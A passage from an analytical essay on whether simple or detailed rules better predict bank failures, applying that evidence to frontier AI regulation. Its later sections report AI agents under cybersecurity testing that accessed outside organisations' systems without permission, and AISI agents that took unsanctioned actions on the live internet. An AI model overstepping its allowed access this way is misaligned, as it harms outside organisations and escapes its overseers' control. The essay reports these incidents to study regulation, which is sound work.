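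Simulations also can't reproduce genuine Knightian uncertainty. The simulated investors and banks don't know the true probabilities, but the researcher does, because the program needs them to generate the data. The program therefore tests only ignorance about a known process. The 92 years of bond defaults include the Great Depression, so the simulated banks can at least encounter another one. The AI industry has no comparable record, so a simulation of it would include only the catastrophes the programmer had thought of.

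## Studies of failed banks: which measures picked them out

The financial crisis gave economists real bank failures to study instead of simulated ones. Dozens of the world's largest banks failed or needed rescue between 2007 and 2009. They had published accounts beforehand, so researchers could check which ratios in the 2006 figures already separated the banks that failed from those that survived.

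### Large banks and small ones

Haldane and Madouros started with about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it went into resolution (a formal procedure for dealing with a failing bank) or a government had to intervene, and 37 banks met this definition. They compared each bank's leverage ratio with its risk-weighted capital ratio, using the same measure of capital in both.

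The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. In a regression, each extra point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure. An extra point on the risk-weighted ratio was associated with about 15% lower odds, but this estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

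With only 37 failures, the estimate is too imprecise to prove that the risk weights were worthless. Haldane and Madouros have clearer evidence from the 45 banks for which they had fuller data. They used a statistic called pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every bank the same probability of failure. It was 0.02 for the risk-weighted ratio, 0.18 for the leverage ratio and 0.22 for the simplest market measure, the bank's stock-market value divided by its total assets.

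Their data also show that a simple rule needs a well-chosen threshold as well as a simple measure. The leverage ratio that would have guarded the largest banks against failure in this crisis was above 7%, and the ratio that best balanced missed failures against false alarms was around 4%. Both are above Basel III's 3% minimum.

Haldane and Madouros then repeated the comparison on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional, of which 442 had gone into receivership since 2007. This time the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure. It was statistically significant at the 1% level, while the leverage ratio was not significant even at the 10% level.

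When they put both ratios into one regression, a higher leverage ratio went with *more* failures. This looks absurd until one writes out how the two ratios are related:

leverage ratio = risk-weighted ratio × (risk-weighted assets / total assets)

If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with a higher average risk weight. The regression therefore implies that, among American banks with equal risk-weighted ratios, those with riskier assets failed more often. The Basel weights, though crude, contained information about which small American banks were in danger.

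Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so the ratio may have become a less reliable measure once it was a target, as Goodhart's law predicts. Or small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work.

### Five indicators against a constant

Haldane and Madouros tested whether detail helps even with simple banks by using the five parts of CAMEL, the supervisors' acronym for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They measured each with one number from the bank's accounts (for management, the ratio of costs to income) and fitted a regression with all five to the American data. All five indicators had the expected sign on the full sample.

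To imitate a supervisor with much less information, they then drew 100 banks at random, fitted the five-indicator model to them, and used it to predict failures among about 4,300 other banks. They repeated this 10,000 times with new draws. For comparison, they fitted models that each used only one of the indicators, as well as a constant, which gives every bank the sample's average failure rate.

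With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted worse than each indicator did alone, and worse than the constant. With 1,000 banks, it beat the constant but still did worse than a model that used only liquidity (the share of assets held as cash, government bonds and deposits at other banks).

About 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contained around five failures. The regression had to estimate five coefficients and an intercept from so few failures that it overfitted, as the theory of bias and variance predicts.

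The constant's better score is less impressive than it sounds, though. Haldane and Madouros scored the models by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When 95% of banks survive, predicting a 5% chance of failure for every bank gives an error of only about 0.05, and a model that is wrongly confident about a few banks easily does worse. But a constant ranks all banks equally, so it can't help a supervisor decide which one to inspect first. The test didn't measure ranking, so the five-indicator model might have ranked banks better than chance even while its probabilities were badly off.

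### Choosing a cut-off

Regulators usually need a yes-or-no answer, so they need a cut-off for each measure. Aikman and colleagues searched for the best cut-offs on a larger sample of 116 big banks from 25 countries, 42 of which they classed as failed by the end of 2009. The classification took some judgement, because governments rescued most of the weak banks before they defaulted. The team generally counted a bank as failed if it met at least three of six conditions, such as partial nationalisation, large state guarantees or heavy liquidity support, but they overrode this test in a few cases. For example, they counted UniCredit as a survivor because it had considered government help but not taken it.

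For each of eleven indicators, the study looked for the cut-off with the largest gap between the hit rate (the share of failed banks it flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of surviving banks it flags). For the leverage ratio, this was 4.15%. Flagging every bank below that level gave a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, which is roughly 31 of the 42 failed banks and about 26 of the 74 survivors.

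| Indicator | Best cut-off | Flag if | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 4.15% | lower | 39 |
| Market value / total assets | 10.14% | lower | 40 |
| Wholesale funding (borrowing from financial markets) | $177 billion | higher | 40 |
| Loans / deposits | 1.42 | higher | 34 |
| Market value / risk-weighted assets | 16.82% | lower | 30 |
| Wholesale funding / total liabilities | 0.34 | higher | 22 |
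| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 8.72% | lower | 22 |
| Growth of total assets | 11.2% | higher | 20 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 1.02 | lower | 14 |
| Core funding ratio | 0.47 | lower | 14 |
| Liquid assets / total assets | 0.04 | lower | 14 |

These gaps should be compared with what chance would produce, rather than with zero, because the search picks each cut-off to fit the same banks used to judge it. If each bank were given a random number, the cut-off that best separated the 42 failures from the 74 survivors would produce a gap of about 12 points on average, and of more than 24 points one time in twenty. The leverage ratio's gap of 39 points is far larger than chance would produce. The risk-weighted ratio's gap of 22 points is not clearly larger. The net stable funding ratio, a more elaborate measure of whether a bank's funding is likely to stay in place, has a gap of 14 points, which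 is about what chance would produce.

Three of the simplest measures performed best, but other simple measures did worse. The share of liquid assets did as badly as the net stable funding ratio, and asset growth came eighth. The dollar amount of wholesale funding partly reflects a bank's size, and governments are more likely to rescue big banks, so this measure may have predicted rescues as well as weakness.

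Aikman and his co-authors point out that in 2005 and 2006 banks still reported their risk-weighted ratios under Basel I, which had five risk weights. The "complex" measure that lost was therefore fairly crude, and they say this kind of exercise can't show whether Basel II's more complex weights did worse in practice. Haldane and Madouros had described the large banks in their sample as users of complex internal models, but the 2006 ratios didn't yet depend on such models, apart from the models for market risk allowed since 1996. The failed banks are evidence that equal weights beat a few coarse ones, while the evidence against rules with thousands of estimated parameters comes from simulations of loans and asset prices.

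### A tree with four questions

Aikman and colleagues also built a rule that falls between a single ratio and a regression, called a fast-and-frugal tree. It asks up to four yes-or-no questions and stops as soon as an answer settles the matter:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the bank's market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, clear it.
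4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, flag it. Otherwise, clear it.

UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so the tree flags it at once. A regression would have offset this against the bank's high market value and low ratio of loans to deposits, and might have given a weaker warning. The Swiss authorities later had to support UBS. Wachovia, an American bank, passes the questions on capital, with a leverage ratio of 5.6%. It had a lot of wholesale funding, but its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits, so the tree clears it. Wachovia failed, partly because of its large holdings of subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

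Over the whole sample, the tree caught 82% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 50% of those that survived. Compared with the leverage ratio alone, it caught three or four more failures and wrongly flagged about eleven more survivors. The tree is the better rule if missing a failing bank is more than about three times as bad as investigating a sound one.

Aikman and his co-authors then compared trees with a logistic regression on the same indicators. They fitted both to a random 70% of the banks, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this 1,000 times. With all four indicators, the regression did better than trees built by an algorithm. When they removed the level of wholesale funding, the algorithm's trees tended to do better. The tree they had designed by hand did slightly better than the algorithm's. However, they had picked the indicators by looking at all the banks, including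 those later used for testing, so every method benefited somewhat from hindsight. A regression with four variables is also much simpler than an internal risk model. The comparison shows that discarding some of the information in four good indicators makes predictions only a little worse, which is a more modest claim than Haldane and Madouros made.

### When one ratio stops being enough

A stricter cut-off raises a rule's hit rate but also produces more false alarms. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) traced this trade-off for the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted capital ratio and the net stable funding ratio, using 2006 figures for 76 banks with more than $100 billion of assets. Their combined rule flags a bank if it falls below the threshold on at least one of the three ratios. For every hit rate between 5% and 95%, they looked for the thresholds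 that produced the fewest false alarms.

Buckmann and colleagues found that the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures together at hit rates up to 80%. Above 80%, the combination produced fewer false alarms. They argue that this higher range is the one that matters, because the failure of a large bank costs society far more than an unnecessary investigation.

The last few failures are hard to catch with any single measure because those banks looked healthy on it and were weak elsewhere. To catch Wachovia with the leverage ratio alone, for example, a regulator would have had to set the cut-off above 5.6%. That would also have flagged more than half of the banks that survived, since the median survivor in the sample used by Aikman and colleagues had a leverage ratio of 4.69%. A combined rule can catch some of these failures through another ratio without raising the leverage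 threshold.

The thresholds that catch 85% of the failures illustrate this:

| Rule | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Net stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |
| Leverage ratio alone | 5.00% | – | – |
| Risk-weighted ratio alone | – | 9.04% | – |
| Net stable funding ratio alone | – | – | 109% |

Each threshold in the combined rule is lower than the one that the same ratio would need by itself.

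Some of the combination's advantage comes from the method. A rule with three thresholds is equivalent to a rule with one if the other two are set so low that no bank falls below them, so it can never do worse on the banks used to choose the thresholds. Buckmann and his co-authors also ran tests on banks they had left out when choosing the thresholds, and conclude that the results generally support a small set of ratios. The best-supported rule for large banks therefore uses a few ratios rather than one, though three ratios with one threshold each are still very simple by the standards of Basel II.

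A legislator who relies on a compute threshold for AI faces the same problem when trying to catch nearly every dangerous model. If a few of those models used little compute, the threshold has to be low enough that it also covers a great many harmless ones. A second trigger of a different kind might catch those few while covering far fewer harmless models.

### Other samples, other rankings

The title of *When Gauging Bank Capital Adequacy, Simplicity Beats Complexity* overstates the paper's results. Seamans (2013), an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, studied the 400 American commercial banks that failed between January 2008 and September 2012. He set the cut-off for each ratio so that it wrongly flagged 5% of surviving banks. One year before failure, the leverage ratio flagged 77% of the failed banks and the risk-weighted ratio 79%. Two years before, the figures were 51% and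 57%.

So the more complex, risk-weighted ratio predicted failure slightly better, and its advantage grew with the length of the forecast. Three years before failure, the typical failed bank had a leverage ratio close to the normal level for all banks, but its risk-weighted ratio was already visibly low. This may be why Haldane and Madouros, who used 2006 figures to predict failures over several years, found a clearer advantage for risk weights among American banks than Seamans, who predicted failures one year ahead. Seamans shows that the simple ratio is almost as good for short forecasts, and he bases his case for it on transparency and accountability.

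His figures for the legal minimum raise more doubt about how well simple rules work in practice. American regulators considered a bank adequately capitalised if both ratios were at least 4%. Two years before the failures, a leverage cut-off of 4% would have missed 79% of them, and a risk-weighted cut-off of 4% would have missed 86%. The typical failed bank fell below 4% only one quarter before it failed. Failed banks also had to correct their reported ratios downwards more often than other banks, so the ratios supervisors saw were sometimes too high. Even a measure that separates weak banks from strong ones quite well gives little warning if the law sets the threshold too low.

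In *What do bankruptcy prediction models tell us about banking regulation?*, Durand and Le Quang (2021) studied 4,707 American banks, with 454 defaults, over a longer period, 2000 to 2018. They used logistic regression and two machine-learning methods, random forests and neural networks. The Basel capital ratio didn't predict defaults better than the leverage ratio, and they conclude that regulators should prefer the leverage ratio because it is far easier to calculate. They also examined 3,529 European banks, with 205 defaults, but the models performed poorly there. Europe has no official list of failed banks, which makes these results harder to interpret.

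Durand and Le Quang's results conflict with Haldane and Madouros's on liquidity. In Haldane and Madouros's CAMEL test, liquidity was the single indicator that outperformed the full model, and banks with more liquid assets failed less often. In Durand and Le Quang's American data, such banks failed more often, perhaps because liquid assets earn little. The two studies cover different years and may not define liquidity in the same way. Still, a supervisor who adopted a simple rule based on liquidity alone after reading about the CAMEL test could have watched the wrong banks, with no other indicators to correct the mistake.

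Bank size also affected the results in Britain. In the Bank of England's *Measure for measure*, Saunders and Willison (2021) studied 118 UK-focused banks with assets from £3 million to over £1 trillion. They applied the same method as Buckmann and colleagues to figures from mid-2007, and counted a bank as distressed if its supervisors gave it the worst risk score at any time before the end of 2008. Twenty-two banks met that definition. At the high hit rates that matter most, the three ratios produced far fewer false alarms among banks with more than £5 billion of assets than among smaller ones, and this difference held under six definitions of distress.

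Saunders and Willison then added the score from 1 to 10 that supervisors had given each bank for the quality of its governance. For small banks, this reduced false alarms when the rule had to catch at least 75% of the distressed ones. For large banks it didn't help. This result calls for caution because supervisors produced both the governance scores and, in the main test, the verdicts of distress, so a low opinion of a bank could have influenced both. But small banks still had higher false-alarm rates than large ones when Saunders and Willison instead defined distress by actual or narrowly avoided default. The same numerical trigger can evidently work well for one class of firm and badly for another, and expert judgement is more useful where the numbers are poor predictors.

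### How rarity changes the false alarms

Hit rates and false-alarm rates leave out how common the dangerous cases are. Take the leverage ratio's performance in the Dallas study one year ahead, a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and apply the same rates to 10,000 cases:

| Dangerous cases in 10,000 | Dangerous and flagged | Safe but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
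| 500 | 385 | 475 | 45% |
| 100 | 77 | 495 | 13% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.5% |

In a banking crisis, 5% of banks may fail within a few years, and nearly half of the rule's flags would then be correct. If only one case in a thousand is dangerous, more than 98% of the same rule's flags would be wrong. The rule is equally accurate in both situations, but in the second there are far more safe cases for it to flag by mistake.

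Catastrophic harm from AI is presumably closer to the bottom row, which affects what a trigger can reasonably require. A rule that is wrong about most of the models it flags may be acceptable if it leads to a published report or an extra round of tests, but would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban.

### Derivatives that cancel out

All these studies test whether a blunt measure identifies weak banks. A blunt measure can also classify safe activity as dangerous. Noss and Murphy, two other economists at the Bank of England, make this complaint in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, their reply to Haldane.

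In 2012 the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules, chose a simple rule for how much capital banks should hold against derivatives that go through a central counterparty, an institution that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees the trades. The rule, called the Current Exposure Method, charged a fixed percentage of the derivatives' notional value, the amount on which the payments are calculated. Regulators had designed it for small portfolios of bets in one direction, but the centrally cleared portfolios were large, and most of the bets in them offset one another.

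Suppose a bank holds one derivative that gains £100 million if the two-year interest rate rises by one percentage point, and another that loses £95 million if the three-year rate rises by one point. These two rates usually move together, and if both rise by a point the bank gains £5 million. A charge based on notional value doesn't account for the direction of the bets, so it adds the two contracts together as though both could lose money at once. According to Noss and Murphy, portfolios that had never made material losses suddenly faced an enormous charge, and regulators worried that banks would stop using central counterparties, a safety measure, for these portfolios.

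Simple rules aren't always cautious. An even simpler rule would add up all the gains and losses and use only the total, which is £5 million in this example. If the two-year rate then rose by half a point and the three-year rate by a full point, the bank would gain £50 million on one contract and lose £95 million on the other, a net loss of £45 million. The total misses this risk because it is calculated as if all interest rates moved by the same amount. The first rule requires far too much capital and the second far too little, and both ignore how closely the rates are related.

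The replacement sorts interest-rate exposures in each currency into three groups: under one year, one to five years, and over five years. Exposures in different groups may partly offset each other. Noss and Murphy think this is about the right amount of detail, because it captures the main feature of the risk with few enough parameters for regulators to set them sensibly. They argue from one example and don't estimate how much the old rule overcharged. But any measure of gross size will be wrong wherever the regulated firm can offset the danger. A law that counts only a model's training compute likewise doesn't account for safeguards the developer has added.

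### Once banks know the measure

All the prediction studies use figures from a time when most banks had no reason to manage their leverage ratio. The risk-weighted ratio was already the basis of regulation, and Buckmann and his co-authors found that it was the worst predictor of the three. Goodhart's law would explain this, because banks had spent years finding assets with low risk weights and high returns, which improved the ratio without making the banks safer.

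North America allows a rough check, because regulators there also enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis. Buckmann and colleagues found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio in North America, but worse in the rest of their sample. Aikman and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio worked less well for the American banks in their sample.

Haldane and Madouros gave two explanations for the result in their 8,500 American banks. One was Goodhart's law, and the other was that small banks are simple enough for risk weights to work. The banks in the later studies all had more than $100 billion of assets, yet the ranking still reversed, which favours Goodhart's law. This evidence is not decisive, because a sample of 76 banks can't contain many North American ones, and Buckmann and his co-authors point out that the risks themselves may have differed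 between regions.

A measure can also lose predictive power because regulation has made banks safer. Saunders and Willison note that the leverage and funding requirements introduced after the crisis may have fixed real weaknesses, making these ratios more alike across banks and so less useful for telling banks apart. If a minimum of 5% brings every bank up to 5%, the ratio no longer identifies the weak ones, but banks can absorb more losses than before. A study of prediction alone can't distinguish this success from gaming, because both make the measure less predictive.

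A higher leverage minimum makes a bank less safe only if the bank responds by adding enough risk to outweigh the extra capital. Bank A in the earlier comparison of the two ratios had capital of 3, bonds of 80 and company loans of 20, and could survive a 15% loss on the loans if the bonds were safe. Suppose a new leverage minimum of 5% raises its capital to 5, and the bank then swaps bonds for loans. It remains safer than before until its loans reach about 33, when it can again survive only a 15% loss on them. A risk-weighted minimum of 8% would cap its loans at 62.5, so the detailed rule limits how far the bank can exploit the simple one.

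Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang examined this trade-off in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017). In their theoretical model, a binding leverage requirement leads banks to take more risk, but the additional capital more than offsets it. They then tested the prediction on a large sample of European banks and estimated that a leverage requirement would substantially reduce the chance of distress at highly indebted ones. This is closer to evidence about a rule in use than any of the studies of 2006 accounts, and it suggests that banks do respond in the direction the Goodhart objection predicts, but with less damage than it claims.

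Neither ratio showed that Silicon Valley Bank, which American regulators closed on March 10, 2023, was in danger. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported a leverage ratio of about 8% and a risk-weighted Tier 1 ratio of about 15%, well above the respective thresholds of 5.00% and 9.04% that would have caught 85% of the failures in the earlier crisis. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Because it had said it would hold most of the bonds until they matured, accounting rules let it ignore the fall in their price. The hidden loss was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the company's entire equity of about $16 billion. Depositors noticed the loss and withdrew $42 billion in one day.

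The risk weights were wrong for this danger because they treated government-backed bonds as nearly safe. The leverage ratio is supposed to protect against that kind of mistake, but it has the same numerator as the risk-weighted ratio, capital, and capital was mismeasured too. Two measures can back each other up only if their errors are independent. The leverage ratio shows how close a bank is to insolvency only as accurately as the bank's accounts measure its capital.

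### What a supervisor knew in 2006

The researchers derived every cut-off in these studies already knowing which banks had failed. Supervisors in 2006 had much less evidence. Durand and Le Quang's data contain only six American defaults from 2000 to 2006, among roughly 4,000 banks, followed by 333 from 2008 to 2010. The CAMEL test's samples of 100 banks, with about five failures each, therefore come close to the number of recent failures a supervisor could have learned from just before the crisis, though so few can look contrived when the full data contain 442.

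This strengthens the case against fitting a detailed model in 2006. But six failures would also have been too few to choose the best of eleven simple measures, or to show that a 4% cut-off was better than 3%. Supervisors could have used the many failures of the 1980s and early 1990s, if they were willing to assume that banks still failed for the same reasons. Otherwise they would have had to choose by reasoning about how banks fail. Aikman and colleagues did this in part when they put the leverage ratio at the top of their tree, because it directly measures a bank's ability to absorb losses, whatever their cause.

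The 42 failures among the large banks are also not fully independent, because they happened in the same crisis, with many of the same causes, and some banks failed because others had. Using 70% of the banks to predict which of the other 30% failed tests only whether a rule works for other banks in that crisis. Silicon Valley Bank is a reason to doubt that the rule would work in the next one.

A comparable study of AI would need a list of models that went on to cause serious harm, along with the training compute and test results their developers recorded beforehand.

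## The record of AI harm: are data scarce?

Nobody has compiled such a list for AI. Two public collections of AI incidents come closest. One has more than 1,800 entries and the other about 19,000, but very few of these entries concern the kind of harm legislators had in mind when they wrote the frontier AI laws.

### Nineteen thousand entries

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced catalogue of harms and near misses, drawn mostly from news reports. By mid-November 2026 its entries were numbered up to 1,828. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors the world's news automatically and had collected about 19,051 entries by then.

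The totals differ tenfold partly because they include different things. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI led to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly do so. The OECD's total includes both. The hazards dated September 29, 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a McKinsey forecast that 11 million American workers will have to change occupation by 2035, a risk warning in Anthropic's share prospectus, and a bank's opinion that Meta's shopping agent could cost Apple revenue. Language models sort the news into these categories, and the OECD doesn't verify the stories.

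The AI Incident Database is more selective, but most of its entries are also far from catastrophic. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27 entries), political manipulation (25), and errors in court filings and other formal records (19). Only 11 concerned AI agents and cybersecurity. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, the most common purpose of the systems involved is to make deepfake videos. People can make these with models far behind the frontier.

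The collections also don't reliably show how often harm occurs. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries in Atherton's batch are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed some reports about its election and then searched the local press for older cases. These entries are useful to historians of Kosovo's elections, but they would badly mislead anyone who fitted a statistical model to the database. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that companies and others never disclose many incidents, so media reports probably cover only a small subset of them.

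Even the trend is unclear. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but incidents and hazards on the OECD's monitor have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

Experts discussed a standard for "serious" AI incidents in 2024 but didn't agree on one, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. No publicly known incident appears to meet the New York act's definition of a catastrophe (more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage). The closest in scale in Atherton's batch is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. But a military strike doesn't obviously involve any of the dangers that the act lists.

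With a lower bar, the count depends on whether the chatbots caused the harm. Several of the 11 chatbot entries in the same batch concern killings or suicides. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and coached people to hurt themselves or others. If true, these would be serious harms from a frontier developer's product. But they are still allegations, and someone who consulted a chatbot before an attack might have carried it out anyway.

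### Models that reached outside systems

The clearest cases of frontier models acting outside their developers' control have become public since July 2026. In each case below, a model under test entered an outside organisation's computer systems without permission. The dates come mainly from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Developer | Whose systems | When | When the developer or a government disclosed it |
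|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Australian government (a health statistics portal) | June 18 | September 24 |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | July 9–13 | July 21 |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | July 30 |
| Google | Three companies | May | September 18 |
| Meta | One company | Not stated | August 5 |

That makes at most nine organisations, since one could appear under two developers. The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, and the Australian government said they had not accessed personal information.

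Other counts are much higher. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article citing Fortune, says that OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents in October. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on November 16, counted 27 publicly reported cases but said that the company had told state investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these 80 are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.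 That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone.

So the number of incidents is nine, 27, 80 or tens of thousands, depending on what counts as an incident. The lowest figures are the most relevant to a rule meant to prevent harm to outsiders, and they have two further weaknesses as data.

The record is less than a year long and, as in the Kosovo problem, a wave of incidents appears in it when companies start looking. The earliest case on OpenAI's list dates from January 2026, and most are from May or June, but the company found or published them months later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed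 the intrusions. Google disclosed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

The cases are also not independent. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran the tests behind all the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, which are at least seven of the nine. Anthropic later searched more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four cases found as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures. Statisticians can put a rough number on the loss of information. For estimating an average, n cases with a correlation of r between them are worth about

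n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. If r were 0.5, the seven cases would be worth 1.75. The 0.5 is only for illustration, but any large correlation leaves very little.

There is also no single rate to estimate. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in late July, which it disclosed in its *Incident Report*. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, though none succeeded. The first figure is a count of runs that led to unauthorised access and the second is a count of actions, and the tests had different permissions, so a regulator couldn't combine them into a probability that a given model will attack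 somebody.

### What zero catastrophes can show

The absence of catastrophes is also evidence, and statisticians have a shortcut for working out how much, called the rule of three. Suppose that every frontier model has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in each year of use, and that all these model-years are independent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n model-years is then

(1 − p)^n

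The highest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 20 models had each been in use for three years, n would be 60, and a clean record would be compatible with a yearly rate of up to 5% per model. At that rate, 20 models in use at the same time would cause at least one catastrophe in 64% of years.

| Model-years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate per model still compatible with the record |
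|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower, or practically zero. A few years without disaster can't establish whether the risk is tolerable. The independence assumption makes the result too favourable, because models from one developer share training data, methods and safeguards. Sixty model-years might provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The early years also involved much weaker models, which were less able to cause a catastrophe.

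### A trial with nine successes

Researchers can measure some of the steps towards a catastrophe without waiting for one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be relevant to making a dangerous virus.

They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random 76 of them could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

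The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the group without them (6.6%). The rates were similar, but nine successes are too few to tell whether the models made a difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and his co-authors then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes effects ranging from making a beginner about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than doubling the chance.

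Suppose a law prohibited the release of models that multiply a beginner's chance of success by more than 1.5. If the uncertainty around the trial's estimate follows a log-normal curve, which fits the published figures well, there is roughly a 40% chance that the models of mid-2025 would have violated it. That chance falls to about 13% with a limit of 2 and close to zero with a limit of 5. The trial can therefore support a very coarse limit, but it is almost useless for enforcing a precise one.

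A trial large enough to support a precise limit would be hard to run. If 6% of beginners succeed without language models, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold increase, to 9%. That is around 16 times as many participants as Hong and his colleagues had, and each of theirs needed laboratory space for eight weeks. The regulator would also need the result before the next generation of models arrived.

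The trial was large enough to detect the effect its planners expected, since 150 people would have been enough if success rates were 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. A separate panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%. Both groups overestimated how often beginners would succeed and how much the models would help. Advocates of simple rules rely on experienced judgement to choose the rule when data are lacking, as Haldane and Madouros admitted, but here the experienced judges were wrong by a wide margin.

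The models may still pose a risk. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. In the cell culture task, 69% of that group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models improve and people get better at using them. No comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 seems to have appeared, so the best evidence available describes systems more than a year old.

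### Test data and outcome data

Someone who favours detailed rules can reasonably reply that a developer can give a model the same task a thousand times, with or without safeguards, before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from cybersecurity evaluations alone. Nobody can put a bank through a thousand crises to see how often it fails, and a bank supervisor in 2006 had only about six recent American failures to learn from. If the break-even sample size for a detailed rule is a few thousand cases, AI developers can generate that many in a day.

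The reply is correct about test data, which record what a model does in an evaluation. A rule against catastrophe also needs outcome data, which record what happens in the world. For deliberate misuse, the probability of harm is a product of several factors:

P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(the safeguards fail) × P(the model helps enough) × P(the rest of the plan works)

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Evaluations provide a lot of information about whether a model can help and some about whether its safeguards hold. They provide almost none about how many people will try or what else might stop them.

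More runs make the test score more precise, but they don't reduce any mismatch between the score and real danger, just as more data don't remove the bias of a simple rule. The biology trial suggests that the mismatch may be large. Frontier models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet beginners who used them did not complete the core tasks more often than beginners without them.

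Near misses are better evidence than test scores because they involve real systems and real safeguards. AISI's report on its own agents is the sort of disclosure that helped make flying safe. But someone has to notice a near miss and be willing to report it. In October OpenAI published four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. It has made 27 cases public, while California's complaint has 80. If the complaint is right, that gap suggests that voluntary disclosure is incomplete. Outside databases can't supply the missing cases, because the developers' own incidents happened before deployment and MIT's classification puts only 2% of the AI Incident Database's entries at that stage.

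A statistical rule based on near misses would also require an estimate of how many precede each catastrophe, which can't be calculated without any catastrophes. Investigators can still learn a great deal from a single case if they find out why it happened. Anthropic traced its incidents to test machines that had internet access when everyone believed they did not. A rule that developers must check for internet access before every test doesn't depend on a sample size, because it addresses a known cause. Where regulators understand the cause of an accident this well, the shortage of data is a much weaker argument against a specific requirement.

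### A threshold that no failure has tested

Outcome data on catastrophic harm are about as scarce as they could be, so the first condition of the banking argument holds. Regulators who wanted to base a detailed rule's weights on past catastrophes would have no data to fit them to.

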